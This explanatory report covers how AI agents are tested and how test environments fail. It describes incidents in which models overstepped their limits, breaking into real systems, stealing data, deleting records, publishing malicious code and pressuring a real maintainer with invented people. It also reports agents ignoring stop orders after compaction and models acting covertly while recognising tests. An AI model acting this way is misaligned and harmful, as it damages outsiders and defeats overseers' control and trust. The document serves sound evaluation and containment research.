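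Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and disclosed three incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August it found a fourth, from January, in transcripts the review had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and reported no other cases as serious as these four.

| Model | What led it to real systems | What it did there | How it treated signs that they were real |
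|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It could not abort its task | Broke into outside systems | Not yet analysed in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | The fictional target had the same name as a real website | Took credentials and user data, and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It chose a route through a public software registry | Published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Mostly called everything simulated |
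| Internal research model | Its target had shut down after 24 hours | Broke into unrelated organisations' systems | Called the internet a replica, then recognised a real company and stopped |

The shared name caused the most serious impact Anthropic identified in July. Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one online and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, it eventually recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise because the name matched and the exercise network could reach it. When Anthropic replayed parts of these runs with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

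Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that it was on the real internet but dismissed it. It even took the date, 2026, as proof that the environment was staged. To test how much the situation had affected its judgment, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from the run on its own. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, while Mythos 5 had clearly done so for only about 1% of its actions during the run.

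The research model spent longer on whether the internet was real. It ran tests but reached the wrong answer. It read 31% of the evidence from this period as signs of a real system, compared with 66% when a separate copy judged each piece alone.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given its agents internet access so they could download the tools they needed to attack a simulated network. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

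AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models in July 2026. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

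Most of these actions came from one agent working persistently on a very hard task, so the figures are not a general rate of misbehaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task look impossible by permitted means. The faulty prompt explains only part of the behaviour, because agents acted the same way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them, so the runs were no longer independent tests. Starting every run from a fresh copy of the team's own systems would not prevent this, because the messages are on somebody else's website.

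### Attacking people the model had called real

AISI's researchers then investigated why Mythos 5 had gone after the maintainer. Long-running agents periodically replace their full history with a summary, and Mythos 5's summary described real people as simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replaced this wording with neutral language and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. They then did two things with each version of the summary:

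- They let the model continue the task for up to 50 turns, with a program inventing the results of its actions. Nothing reached the real internet.
- They separately asked the model whether continuing would harm a real person and whether it was within the task.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 trials. Preparing an attack counted as continuing, so it did not necessarily complete 25 attacks. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25 trials.

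Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued even though they answered that doing so would harm real people. This mismatch between answers and actions depended on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, it was clear in three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

When Mythos 5 did call the maintainer simulated, its reasons were often poor. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding tool, which Mythos 5 took as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, though many human programmers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 kinds of invalid argument and call the pattern motivated reasoning, because every argument supported the conclusion that let the model continue.

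To see whether the problem went beyond one incident, they also gave eight models 100 invented hacking exercises and counted how often each model tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider:

| Developer | Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
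| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

A low attack rate doesn't always reflect good judgement. When GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did not attack, their reasoning was mainly about practical obstacles, so they might attack more often where it is easier. Some of the newer Anthropic models may have behaved well because they recognised that their conduct was being tested. GPT-6 Astra's rate is also uncertain, because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

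### Faulty containment or faulty judgement?

In July Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The prompt had given the models false information, and they followed the exercise's instructions. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* also attributes the incidents to the evaluation supply chain rather than to four separate model failures. The evidence for this is strong, since all four incidents happened in environments from the same supplier, and Anthropic still believes that none would have occurred if the network had been closed as intended.

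By September, however, Anthropic had withdrawn part of its July explanation, because later experiments cast doubt on inferring what the models believed from what they wrote. The company now says the models reason with a bias towards whatever justifies continuing, and pursue the task recklessly.

The replays of Mythos 5's run are the best evidence for faulty judgement. When Anthropic added signs that the systems were real, the model became more likely to acknowledge this, but its actions did not change significantly. It gave up its original route only when told explicitly that the host was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of replays. The research model's decision to stop, which Anthropic had welcomed in July, also looks less reassuring, because the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays that started from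 the point where it recognised the company.

AISI's incident is also evidence against blaming the misconfiguration alone, because AISI had left that connection open deliberately. But AISI accepts that its design choices contributed. It had judged open access acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved.

Both explanations are partly right, because the open connection made the harm possible and poor judgement led the models to use it as they did. Containment is the more useful starting point for a company that buys access to a model, since the company controls its own network but cannot retrain the model. Switching to a newer model helps only partly. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

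An agent repairing a billing program has not been told to break into anything, and Anthropic considers break-ins by agents unlikely in ordinary use. The PocketOS incident is a more relevant warning for most companies because its agent was a commercial product doing routine work.

### Keeping the shop's tests separate

The shop should give its test agent credentials that work only on the copies, so that the real payment service rejects them, and that allow only what the task needs. The team also has to remove other credentials from the agent's machine, since the PocketOS token was in a file unrelated to the task. The Australian government's guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, recommends short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly.

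**Outbound traffic.** Anthropic now asks organisations that test its unreleased models without the usual safeguards to restrict what their test environments can reach (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). By default, each environment may connect only to the model, and the keys for that connection must stay outside the environment. The shop can adapt this by blocking all outbound traffic except to the copied database, the copied payment service and the model. If the agent needs extra software, the team can install it beforehand.

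Listing forbidden actions in a prompt is a much weaker safeguard, because somebody has to think of every one in advance. In another test, Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen live webpages. The instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. The model sent a police department an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police system flagged the tip as spam and nobody investigated it. Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations, which Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) also reports.

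Invented companies and customers need addresses that cannot belong to anyone. Internet standards reserve endings such as .test and .example for this purpose, along with the domain example.com, which Ruth's email address uses. A reserved name would have avoided the coincidence that misdirected Opus 4.7. A network block is still needed, because an agent with web access could search for a company with a similar name.

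The shop should keep backups in separate storage, under an account that the agent's credentials cannot reach. A delay before permanent deletion gives people time to notice a mistake, if it applies to every way of deleting data. Railway's delay covered deletions made through the dashboard but not through the API, which the agent used.

**Checks before each run.** Anthropic asks testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to confirm that the task has a solution. It also wants them to have the model under test try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access. For ordinary work on the shop's billing program, a shorter list might be enough:

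| Check | Result that allows the run to start |
|---|---|
| Connect to an outside website from the agent's machine | The connection fails |
| Use the agent's token to request a harmless status report from the real payment service | The service rejects the token |
| Search the agent's machine for other passwords and tokens | There are none |
| Send a test refund | It appears only in the copied payment service |
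| Look up every invented company and web address | None belongs to a real organisation |
| Complete the task by hand with the agent's tools | The task is possible |
| Restore the latest backup into an empty database | The data is complete |

The team should run the connection checks from the agent's account, because an administrator's account may have different permissions. A script can repeat most of these checks regularly to catch recent changes that have reopened a connection.

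The agent also needs a permitted way to give up. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a command for ending a broken task without penalty, the model used the command every time, within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

A prompt should state truthfully which systems the agent may use. Anthropic now recommends an instruction such as "You should not access the internet" instead of a claim such as "You do not have internet access". If the claim is false, an agent that reaches a real system has reason to think it is part of the test. The instruction still applies if the network block fails. The shop's prompt could name the copied database and payment service, forbid contact with anything else, and tell the agent to stop and report if it cannot finish.

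Even a clear instruction can lose its effect as the agent works. Anthropic replayed Mythos 5's run from points near its harmful actions and inserted a reminder of what was in scope:

| Turns between the reminder and the next action | Share of replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

These replays began when the model was already pursuing a harmful plan, so an instruction at the start of an ordinary task may work better. But the Australian guidance warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

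A person or program has to monitor each run while it happens. General security monitoring alerted AISI on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned actions began, and its staff then stopped every run within an hour. AISI has since added live monitoring and tighter internet controls. In October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluations.

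A monitor should check the agent's actions and network traffic as well as its stated reasoning. One of Anthropic's new monitors reads transcripts after a run and looks for sabotage and extreme recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it would have classified the environment as simulated, based on the model's reasoning. An alarm that goes off whenever the shop's test machine contacts an unlisted address does not depend on the agent's explanation.

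## Which failures do small, clean or simulated test environments hide?

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, let an email agent called OpenClaw work on a real inbox after it had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue had told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and not to act without approval. It began deleting mail anyway, and kept going while Yue sent messages from a phone telling it to stop. Yue had to run to the computer to stop the agent.

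Yue explained that the real inbox was "too huge and triggered compaction" and that the agent lost the instruction as a result (reproduced in Willison, 2026). Compaction replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary, as happened in Mythos 5's run.

This is Yue's own diagnosis, and it does not explain why the agent ignored the later messages to stop. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the agent wrote afterwards that it remembered the rule and had violated it. That is weak evidence against Yue's explanation, because the agent could have picked up the rule again from Yue's complaint.

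### Volume

A small inbox can't reveal a fault that starts with compaction. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) gives the condition for starting it as

ℓ(*H*) ≥ α*L*

where ℓ(*H*) is the length of the conversation in tokens (the pieces of text a model reads), *L* is the most the model can hold, and α is a share that the program's developer chooses. Suppose *L* is 200,000, α is 0.9 and an email takes 500 tokens. Compaction starts after about 360 emails. A test inbox of 50 emails uses 25,000 tokens, so an agent could pass the test every day for weeks without ever working from a summary.

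*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether compaction, which summarizes earlier conversation to save context, makes agents break rules. Seven models each received a rule, such as not emailing anyone outside the company, then a long stretch of ordinary work, then a request that would break the rule. No model broke it while the full conversation was in context. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of runs, ranging from 0% to 59% by model. Chen also wrote summaries by hand for one model. That model broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary left the rule out and never when Chen put it back.

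Chen used very short summaries, so 30% is not a typical rate for commercial products. The effect was also much larger for a company's own rules than for actions that models already tend to refuse, such as leaking a security key. Yue's instruction was closer to a company rule, since deleting old mail is normally harmless.

Standard benchmarks can miss the loss of instructions when an agent compacts its conversation into a summary. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied agents on long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one of the rules, and the tenth left out about two. Yet among the models that compacted regularly, the two with the largest contexts scored nearly the same when they compacted earlier and more often. An agent can reread its program files after a summary, but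 the rules exist only in the conversation. A test that grades only the finished program would not detect that the summary had left them out.

A small volume of test data can also hide simpler faults. If the shop's payment service returns 100 orders per page and no test customer has more than 12, an agent that never requests the second page will still get every total right.

### Rare values

A fault that affects very few rows may be missing from the test data altogether. If a condition occurs in a share *p* of rows, the chance that a random sample of *n* rows contains none of them is

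(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

For a condition in 1 of 10,000 rows, the results are:

| Rows in the sample | Chance that the condition is absent |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 37% |
| 30,000 | 5% |
| 46,000 | 1% |

The formula assumes that the full table is much larger than the sample. As a rule of thumb, a team needs about 3/*p* rows for a 95% chance of including at least one case.

Faults that depend on two rows are harder to catch. Ruth Okafor's double charge occurs only when both of her accounts are present, and the second has a capital R in its email address. If the team copies a random 10% of customers, each account has a 1 in 10 chance of being included, but the chance of including both is about 1 in 100. If production contained 200 such pairs, the copy would have about two. The team could keep pairs together by converting email addresses to lower case and sampling by address, but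 it would first have to suspect that duplicate addresses matter.

Generators fitted to real tables also lose rare values. *TabQueryBench* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) ran the same analytical queries on real tables and on synthetic versions of them, using 49 datasets and 11 generators. The best generator overall scored 0.75, compared with 1 for the real data. At best, the synthetic tables kept only about 40.7% of the rare values. An agent tested on such a table would never see most of the rare values, even if the table did well on the usual fidelity measures. But reproducing more of them could expose people, as happened with the only person from the Netherlands in the Adult dataset.

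### Dirty records and long histories

Real records contradict each other. Suppose the orders table marks an order as refunded, but the payment service has no record of a refund. In production, an agent has to find out which is right. In a clean test environment, the two always agree, so an agent that reads only the orders table passes the test.

Some builders deliberately make their test data messy. *CITBench* (2026), a benchmark for processing tables, randomly inserts missing values, outliers and alternative column names. Era, the generator of fictional companies, adds inconsistent capitalization and placeholder text to its internal databases. According to Gruenbaum and colleagues, Era leaves identifiers and values shared by several systems intact so that the systems still match. This keeps the questions answerable, but Era then doesn't test how an agent handles a customer whose ID is wrong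 in one of those systems.

Old records cause other problems because the meaning of a column can change over time. Suppose the shop stored order totals in cents until 2021 and has stored them in dollars since. A test database with three months of recent orders contains only totals in dollars. In production, an agent that adds up a customer's lifetime spending would count an old 48-dollar lamp as 4,800 dollars.

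A long generated history can still be unrealistic. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) warn in *Do Generative Models Keep Time?* that a generator can match every column's distribution and every link between tables while its timestamps repeat or run backwards. An agent looking for the first failed payment in such data could find a refund dated before the purchase.

### Permissions, delays and service failures

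Developers often test an agent with an administrator's account and then give it one with fewer permissions in production. A blocked command produces an error message, but a database can also hide rows from the account without any error, which is more misleading. If the account can read only one region's orders, the agent may report that region's sales as the whole company's.

A copied service on the same machine usually answers at once, and a test in which every request gets a prompt answer does not show whether an agent can handle a lost reply safely. In production, the payment service may process Ruth's refund and then lose the connection before it replies. The agent sees only that the request timed out. If it assumes the refund failed and tries again, Ruth may get her money twice. An agent can avoid this by checking the refund's status first, or by attaching a reference that lets the service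 recognise a repeated request.

Delay can also mislead an agent that writes to one database and reads from a lagging copy. For example, the agent may cancel an order, read the copy a moment later, find the order still active and conclude that the cancellation failed.

### Terminal agents in altered environments

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, measured how well agents cope when such an assumption turns out to be false. Their agents work in a terminal, where they run commands to complete tasks. A program called AGNI makes a changed version of each task:

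1. It collects successful attempts at the original task and looks for assumptions behind them, for example that the agent can write to a certain folder.
2. It breaks one of these assumptions, perhaps by making the folder read-only. The instructions and the grading stay the same.
3. It checks that the original reference solution now fails and that an adapted one works.
4. It runs a strong model on the changed task and keeps the task only if the model succeeds at least once.

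Seven models attempted 345 pairs of original and changed tasks. Their average success rates were:

| Task collection | Original tasks | Changed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Endless Terminals | 84.1% | 53.4% |
| TB-Lite | 63.6% | 37.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 56.2% | 39.8% |

The changes also reversed some rankings. On the first collection, GPT-5.4-mini scored higher than Kimi-2.6 on the original tasks (94.5% to 92.7%) but lower on the changed ones (61.9% to 74.7%). A company that chose between them based on the original tasks would have picked the model that handled the changes worse.

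When the instructions disclosed the change, the models recovered 71.7% of the lost success on average. Models also sometimes noticed the change but did not adapt to it. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognised it in about 80% of attempts, but GPT-5.5 revised its approach in 77.5% and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%. The weaker models more often repeated commands that had already failed.

AGNI targets each change at something a successful attempt relied on and discards changes that leave the reference solution working, so these drops do not estimate how much worse an agent will do in production. Most differences between a test and production will matter less than these changes, but production can also differ in several ways at once, which Singh and colleagues did not test.

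Under this grading, an agent can succeed by making a read-only folder writable again, but in a company, somebody may have locked that folder for a reason. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can complete a task by harmful means, and they recommend grading its conduct as well as the result.

### Simulated users

Many tests use a language model to play the customer. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) examines how well this works on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests such as returns and changes to orders. With GPT-4o as the agent throughout, changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate on 115 shop tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%. A company could mistake a difference of that size for an improvement in its agent.

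They then gave 18 of the tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The tasks covered six levels of difficulty, from those the agent had never completed in five runs with a simulated customer to those it had always completed, so its average success rate in simulation was 50% by design. With US participants, the average was 45.2%. The two rates differed more at individual levels, by 15.1 percentage points on average, but these differences partly cancelled out in the overall average. On the hardest tasks, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time with people and 0% in simulation. On tasks with a 60% success rate in simulation, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people.

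Chance may explain some of the improvement on the hardest tasks. An agent that fails five times in a row may have been unlucky, so new simulated runs would probably have gone better too. Chance is a weaker explanation for the drop from 60% to 39.0%, although each level had only three tasks.

The simulation was also less accurate for some groups. Among US participants, the success rate was 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulation's results differed from theirs by an average of 11.7 and 20.3 points, respectively. The simulated customers were more polite than people and asked more questions.

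The researchers also read 45 failed conversations of each kind to find out who had caused the failure:

| Cause of the failure | With simulated customers | With people |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| The customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Something else | 8.9% | 2.2% |

People misunderstood instructions or followed only part of them. A team that tested only with simulated customers might focus on correcting the agent's commands, even though real customers would benefit more from an agent that checks what they meant.

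GPT-4o is an old model, and simulators have since improved. *MIMESIS* (2026), using a similar measure of the gap between simulated and human results, reports an error of 0.069 for its purpose-trained simulator and 0.188 for GPT-5.5 in the same role. It also warns that a simulator can copy people's style without reproducing how difficult they are to serve. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) found that which simulator does best depends on the measure, so a team has to decide whether it cares most about the overall success rate or about which conversations fail and why.

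### When the test is wrong about a good agent

The customer caused 40.0% of the simulated failures, but these still count against the agent's score. A test can therefore understate a competent agent's ability as well as hide a poor agent's faults.

A broken tool has the same effect. If the copied payment service rejects every valid refund, even a perfect agent will fail all the refund tasks. Era's test program reads back each simulated product's records before asking any questions. If the records are wrong, it reports the affected questions as not asked. The answer key can also be wrong. If a question asks for the three customers with the most support tickets, and two customers tie for third place, there are two correct answers. Gruenbaum and colleagues search for such ties before releasing a set of questions.

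Impossible tasks can make an agent's score too low or too high. If the test expects a refund that the shop's policy forbids, a careful agent fails for following the policy. An agent that does nothing passes when the test correctly expects no refund. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study of ten agent benchmarks that found flawed tasks in seven. In one of them, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks.

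A false failure can lead to a bad safety decision. For example, a team may blame the agent's permissions and widen them when the real cause was a broken tool.

### Injecting faults

Fault injection means creating a problem on purpose to see how a system responds. For the shop's agent, the tests could include:

| What the ordinary test lacks | Fault to inject | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| A long conversation | Force a summary halfway through | The agent still asks before deleting anything |
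| Rare values | Misspell a plan as "premuim" | The agent reports the account instead of skipping it |
| Contradictory records | Mark an order as refunded in only one system | The agent checks the other system |
| Restricted permissions | Refuse access to a table | The agent reports the problem and does not look for another password |
| Service failures | Process a refund but withhold the reply | The agent checks the refund before trying again |
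| Confused customers | Give the wrong order number, then correct it | The agent leaves the first order alone |

Forcing a summary would have been an easy way to test Yue's diagnosis, because it doesn't require a large inbox. If the rule disappears from the summary, the program can add it back after every summary. In Chen's main experiment, this reduced violations from 30% to zero and used about 47 tokens. Preventing the mail account from deleting anything without approval is safer still.

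Fault injection tests only the problems somebody thought of. AGNI reduces this limitation by starting from what successful agents relied on, but it still breaks one assumption at a time. The results are also a poor guide to how often an agent will fail in production, because the team decides how often each fault occurs. If the payment service times out in half the tests but once in 5,000 real requests, the overall pass rate in testing is not an estimate of the pass rate in production.

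Injected faults can also be used for training. Singh and colleagues trained a small model on a mixture of original and changed tasks. It solved 27.6% to 29.5% of changed tasks it had not seen, compared with 11.1% for the same model trained on an equal number of unchanged tasks. It still solved more than half of the original versions, so a large gap between original and changed tasks remained after training.

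### Testing at production scale

A test with as much data as production can reveal problems with long conversations, paging and slow queries. A branch of the production database provides that volume cheaply and includes the rare values that occur in real data, unless masking has removed them.

Meta tests its data-processing systems with a bank of queries and synthetic data that resembles production data. In *Compute Engine Testing with Privacy-Compliant Production-Like Synthetic Data*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues explain that hand-written queries and datasets are not enough to test these systems, and that using customers' data is either impossible or a heavy burden.

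Size alone does not make data realistic. Ten million tidy orders contain no more contradictions than a thousand. A full-sized test database also lacks live traffic, so the agent never encounters a colleague changing an order that the agent is working on.

### Comparing the same tasks in both environments

The most direct check is to run the same tasks in the test environment and in production. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) did this for simulated customers by replacing them with people in 165 tasks. The agent and the grading stayed the same, so any consistent difference in the results comes from the customers.

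The comparison has to look at individual tasks, because averages can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose the shop runs 100 tasks in both environments:

| | Passes in production | Fails in production |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes in the test** | 70 | 15 |
| **Fails in the test** | 10 | 5 |

The agent passes 85 of 100 tasks in the test environment and 80 in production. Although the totals differ by only five, the two environments give different results on 25 tasks. The team should first investigate the 15 tasks that pass only in the test environment. Agents also vary from run to run, so the team should repeat each task several times in both environments before attributing a difference to the environment.

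A small comparison can easily miss a serious fault. An agent that fails one task in ten has about a 4% chance of passing 30 independent tasks in a row (0.9<sup>30</sup> ≈ 0.042). An agent that fails one task in 1,000 will pass all 30 about 97% of the time.

The tasks that most need comparing are also the hardest to run in production. The shop can let an agent look up real orders and issue a few small refunds to staff accounts. It can't let the agent delete real customers' records to see whether the agent asks first. Even for safe tasks, results may differ between test and production because the agent recognises the test and behaves differently.

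## Do agents recognise a test, and can replaying real work give a truer result?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. An agent that recognises a test may be more careful than it would be with real customers, or less careful if it concludes that its actions have no consequences, as Mythos 5 did when it treated real people as simulated. Either way, the test result is weaker evidence of how the agent will behave in production.

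### Recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it

Researchers separately measure whether a model can tell a test from real use when asked, whether it mentions unprompted that it might be in a test, and whether it behaves differently as a result. They do this because a model that can recognise a test does not always mention it or change its behaviour.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can recognise a test when asked. They showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked up to five questions about each record, such as whether somebody would use the model's output or score it. Each record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The AUC, here the probability that a record from a test scores higher than one from real use, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89 across the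 models. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the company's newest model did better than its older ones.

A direct question may lead a model to look for clues it would otherwise have ignored, so these figures are closer to an upper limit on what models notice during ordinary work. That holds only if the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

A model can recognise a test without writing anything about it, so counting its unprompted remarks gives only a lower limit on how often it does. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, searched for such remarks in simulated research tasks. With reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases, and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%.

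The effect of test awareness on behaviour is hardest to measure, because researchers have to change the model's awareness while keeping the situation the same. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), presenting findings by Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research, reports that removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it had the opposite effect. But a model that recognises a test may still misbehave. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Meta's Muse Spark named Apollo in its reasoning, called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots" and still took covert actions.

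### Suspicion that the model does not mention

Anthropic has tried to detect evaluation awareness in a model's internal state. As a language model works, it represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers trained one copy of Claude to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. Training reduces the average of

‖*h* − *r*(*d*(*h*))‖²

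where *h* is the original activation, *d*(*h*) is its description and *r* rebuilds an activation from the description. The closer the rebuilt numbers are to the originals, the more information the description must have preserved.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports how often the descriptions contained signs of evaluation awareness:

| What Claude was doing | Share with signs of awareness |
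|---|---|
| A test of destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files | 16% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark | 26% |
| Real conversations from users who allowed training on them | Under 1% |

In the test of destructive actions, Claude never mentioned that it might be in a test, so a team that read only Claude's reasoning would have found no evaluation awareness.

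The percentages depend heavily on how the researchers counted. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, the full paper on the method, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) examined 50 random points in each transcript and counted the whole transcript if any point showed awareness. Examining more points would probably have given a higher figure. The descriptions can also be false, since they sometimes mention details that are not in the text. In one test, about blackmail, the method found less awareness than the model openly stated.

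The figures are therefore more useful for comparing situations than for estimating how strongly a model suspects a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked such comparisons by rewriting the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more natural. For example, they turned a chemistry exam question into a message from someone trying to identify a compound made in the lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all eleven. Neither source shows whether Claude would have deleted more files if it had not suspected a test.

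### Clues in the environment and clues in the task

An agent might recognise the shop's test environment from a customer called Test User or a payment service that always replies at once. The team can fix both, but a clue in the task itself is harder to remove. For example, a request to help with the agent's own replacement might suggest a test, but the team needs that request to see how the agent handles it.

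Souly and colleagues separated the two kinds of clue at the UK AI Security Institute. They started from sessions in which the institute's staff had used Claude Code for real work:

1. A language model summarised the task in each session.
2. The researchers gave the same tasks to models in a simulated environment, where another model played the user and invented the results of tool calls.
3. They showed models a real session and a simulated one, and asked which was more likely to be a test.
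4. They repeated the comparison with simulated tasks that gave the agent an opportunity to sabotage safety research.

In the first comparison, the tasks were of the same kind, so most clues had to come from the environment. The models did little better than guessing. The best was right 62% of the time and most were below 50%. The same software produced the environment for the sabotage tasks, but the models recognised those tasks as tests more often than not. Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by the four models they tested. Because the models could recognise these tasks, that result is weaker evidence of how they would behave in real research work.

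The simulation was an improved version of Petri, an open-source program that uses one model to test another. The researchers had inspected the requests that Claude Code sends to Anthropic and copied Claude Code's tools and way of working. When Sonnet 4.5 compared the two versions, it judged the improved one less like a test 74% of the time.

Writing style may partly explain the near-chance result. Sonnet 4.5 wrote the replies in all the real sessions, while each judging model wrote the replies in its own simulated sessions. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues later found that which model wrote the replies accounted for 11.25% of the variation in how test-like real conversations looked. Claude models' replies generally looked more like real use, whichever model was judging. A model with accuracy clearly below 50% could be noticing a difference but misinterpreting it.

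A suspicious-looking task is less of a problem in a test if agents also receive such tasks in production, because they may suspect a test there as well. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, found that Sonnet 4.5 judged real conversations containing harmful requests to be less realistic than ordinary coding sessions. For example, a strange refund request is not a flaw in a test if the shop's real customers sometimes make such requests.

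### Making an artificial test more realistic

Kissane and colleagues measured realism by showing a judge pairs of sessions, one from a test and one real. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge mistook the test for the real session. At 50%, the judge does no better than guessing.

They used this measure on debugging tasks that tempt an agent to cheat. The agent had to make a program pass an impossible check and was told not to alter the check. In ordinary Petri, the testing model invents the agent's instructions, tools and program files. Giving the testing model real ones to copy or adapt raised the win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. This worked better than a realism filter, in which a separate model rejects unrealistic steps and prompts for new versions.

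The agent, Sonnet 4.5, did not cheat significantly more or less in the more realistic tests. That is mildly reassuring about the older tests, but the judge could still identify most of the new ones as tests. Kissane and colleagues note that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain a situation is real.

Real materials hardly helped when the task itself was the main clue that the agent was being tested. In a scenario where the agent could prevent its own shutdown, the win rate stayed near zero. Rewriting the scenario in more detail raised it to 15.0%, and then adding real materials raised it only to 19.3%.

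Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, spent extra computation on each step of the simulation:

1. The testing model drafts four versions of its next step, such as a user's message or a tool result.
2. A copy of the model under test criticises whatever looks artificial in each draft.
3. The testing model revises each draft twice. After each revision, another copy of the model under test keeps whichever version looks more like real use.
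4. The four surviving versions compete in pairs, and the winner goes into the test.

They also tried running the model under test inside a real agent program, such as Claude Code, so that its instructions and tools matched those in actual use. They tested this second method only on coding tasks. The realism win rates were:

| Model under test | All tasks, ordinary Petri | All tasks, extra computation | Coding tasks, ordinary Petri | Coding tasks, real agent program |
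|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

On coding tasks, combining the methods worked better than using either alone. The low figures for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mean these models could still identify nearly every test when asked. The realism win rate needs some caution because Ahlqvist and colleagues compared each test with small sets of 20 real sessions, and *Measuring eval awareness* describes the measure as fragile.

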